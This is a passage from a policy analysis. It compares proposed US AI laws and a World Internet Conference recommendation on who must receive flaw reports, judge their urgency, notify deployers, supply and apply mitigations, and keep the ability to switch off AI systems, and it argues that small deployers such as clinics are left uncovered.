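None of these four proposals would require an ordinary business to keep a security contact, apply a mitigation by a deadline or be able to switch off its own AI system. The AI Kill Switch Act comes closest, but its revenue threshold excludes nearly all businesses. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would normally cover retrained versions of the model, such as the bank's. It would also bind anyone who knows of the order and works with the developer on the restricted activity, which could include a cloud host.

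Duties on deployers may have to come from the states. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own transparency, auditing and incident reporting rules for developers on catastrophic risks, but would let them keep regulating deployers and users. For example, a state could still require hospitals to be able to switch off an AI system.

The World Internet Conference recommends dividing responsibility according to each party's actual control over models, permissions and applications, its access to information and its ability to respond. Deployers would therefore be responsible for the permissions they grant. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, the Conference also recommends making human takeover, reduced functions, rollback and shutdown possible before deployment. The recommendation sets no deadline or penalty.

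Some of these duties would burden a small business more than others. Even a clinic with two doctors can keep a security contact, and it can usually switch the system off easily if it has a fallback. Meeting a deadline is the hardest of the three. CISA's three-day limit applies to government agencies, while a clinic may have no one who can install a repaired model within a month. The clinic could probably meet a short deadline if it only had to remove the assistant's permission to send email and had longer to make the repair.

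The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want to spare small companies. In the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin argues that smaller innovators should spend their time building technology instead of dealing with red tape. Size is a sensible test for developers, because training the most advanced models costs so much. It works less well for deployers, because a small business's assistant can do more harm than a large one's. A small clinic's assistant may have access to thousands of patient records, while a large shoe shop's may only recommend shoes. Exempting every small deployer would leave those patients unprotected, but applying the same rules to everyone would burden thousands of businesses whose assistants can do little harm.

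### Which tasks would still have no owner?

| Task | Ortega's regime | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act | What nobody has to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the report | Agency, within 24 hours | Homeland Security, within 15 days | Commerce, within 72 hours, and from the public | Commerce, within 7 days | **Answer an outside finder** |
| Judge the urgency | Developer, then agency | Homeland Security, after an incident | Developer, verifier and Commerce | Developer, then Commerce | **Rate how urgent a flaw is for each deployer** |
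| Tell those affected | Agency warns the target in Ortega's example | Company tells operators and users about an order | No notice to deployers in the reporting rules | No notice to deployers | **Tell deployers about the flaw itself** |
| Supply a mitigation | Developers, if the agency orders it | Company, if Homeland Security orders it | Developer, after a recommendation or order | No duty to repair | **Repair an ordinary flaw by a fixed date** |
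| Apply it | Developers | Company under the order | Developer, and others an order binds | No duty | **Protect an ordinary deployer's own system** |
| Confirm it | No specific check | Company confirms, Homeland Security verifies | Verifier, for very large developers | No specific check | **Check that deployers have applied the fix** |

The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would fill the gap for outside finders, but not the one for deployers.

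Ortega's agency would probably learn of the 14 December jailbreak by the next day, and the Department of Commerce within a week. Either could warn the insurer, the travel agency, the bank and the clinic, but none of the four proposals would require either of them, or the developer, to do so.
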